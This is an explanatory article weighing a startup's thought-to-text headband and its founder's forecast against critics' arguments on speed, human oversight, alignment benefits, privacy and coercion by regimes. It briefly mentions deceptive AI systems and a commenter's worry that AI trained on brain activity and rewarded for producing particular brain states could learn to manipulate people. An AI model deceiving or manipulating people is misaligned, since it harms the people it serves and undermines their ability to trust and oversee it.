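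The first scene is the easiest to test, and it seems to be set too early. It takes place among Conduit's own staff, so it needs only a working prototype, but even that would require shrinking a four-pound helmet to a band. The bigger problem is the training data, which pairs brain activity with things people went on to type or say. Someone making coffee isn't about to say anything to a computer, and Conduit hasn't shown that its model can find a useful instruction in that person's thoughts. The later scenes depend on this one and on technology for writing to the brain, which the company hasn't started building.

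Thought-to-text also has to beat simpler ways of giving silent commands. Ghoshal (2026) reports in *Lip-reading headphones designed to replace your keyboard* that the startup Tacit is developing headphones that use radio sensors to turn silent lip movements into text and commands. Users would still have to form the words, which Bashkansky wants to make unnecessary, but the headphones would not have to interpret brain signals.

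### Does it keep people in charge?

Bashkansky calls her forecast "literally a human-in-the-loop vision of the future", in which AI empowers people instead of replacing them. A human in the loop usually means a person who can check or stop what a machine does. In her 2027 scene, the instructions are based on her wishes but go out automatically, before she has read them or even put them into words. A wrong guess about a passing thought therefore becomes an action. A confirmation step would fix this but make the system somewhat slower.

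Her better argument is that the headband would help AI understand what its user wants. She imagines that using AI without it would feel like talking to a powerful alien that is trying to help but isn't sure what she wants. A richer signal of intent would help a system that is already trying to do what its user wants. It would do much less about the deceptive systems that worried her as a student, because the headband reads only the user's mind.

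Critics doubt that the faster connection would matter much. Decker, in *No, We Should Not Develop Telepathy*, points out that many people already type quickly and can dictate when typing is too slow. He adds that AI agents need fewer instructions as they work alone for longer. Keller, in *Don't Build Mindreading*, accepts that the benefits for alignment research are real but doubts that they are large, and cites "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. The promise that such teams would reliably beat computers alone has faded. Chess is a narrow case, since everyone agrees on what counts as winning. In most work people also have to decide what they want, and their input on that stays valuable however capable the machine is.

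A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Don't Build Mindreading* came closer to Bashkansky's position, arguing that the technology would complement people and extend their economic and military edge over AI for a while. But another feared that training AI on brain activity would teach it to manipulate people, especially if developers rewarded it for producing particular brain states. Conduit's published method uses the recordings only to predict text, so that worry is about what later developers might do with the data.

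### Privacy and coercion

Sunil reports that some readers on X objected to the word "non-invasive" because they consider reading thoughts invasive with or without surgery. Bashkansky was using the word in its medical sense, which has nothing to do with privacy.

Keller mainly argues that mind-reading helps rulers who govern without consent more than it helps anyone else. People who work together willingly gain little from detecting disloyalty, but a dictator could find doubters before they learn how many others share their doubts. Decker thinks a regime would only need to scan its security forces, since uprisings succeed when soldiers refuse to shoot. He notes that the US government already screens people in sensitive jobs with polygraphs, and says the public has been lucky that they don't work. He also fears that people would be punished for intrusive thoughts, even in democracies. His advice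 to Conduit's staff was "Go back to work at OpenAI!"

Some commenters defended the technology, arguing that reliable lie detection could free innocent prisoners and expose corrupt officials, and that the US constitution already limits forced mind-reading. Those limits wouldn't protect people in a dictatorship, who are the critics' main concern. Another commenter expected the technology to remain limited to words that a trained user deliberately focuses on. That describes today's systems fairly well, and a four-pound helmet is hard to use on anyone who won't cooperate. But it would no longer be true if Conduit could decode thoughts the user isn't trying to send, which Bashkansky's 2027 scene depends on.

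Keller also argues that a company can't keep such technology to itself, because its datasets, suppliers and former employees help others build it. Conduit could still reduce some risks, for example by processing brain data only on the user's device, but this would not stop a government from building its own version.

Bashkansky has not answered these arguments in detail. On LessWrong, a commenter who claimed to have written the Conduit post replied to Keller but declined to discuss the substance "for now". Other readers called the commenter Naomi. One reader disliked the silence on such serious moral criticism. Another thought it fair to give her time, saying most people need a while to respond well.
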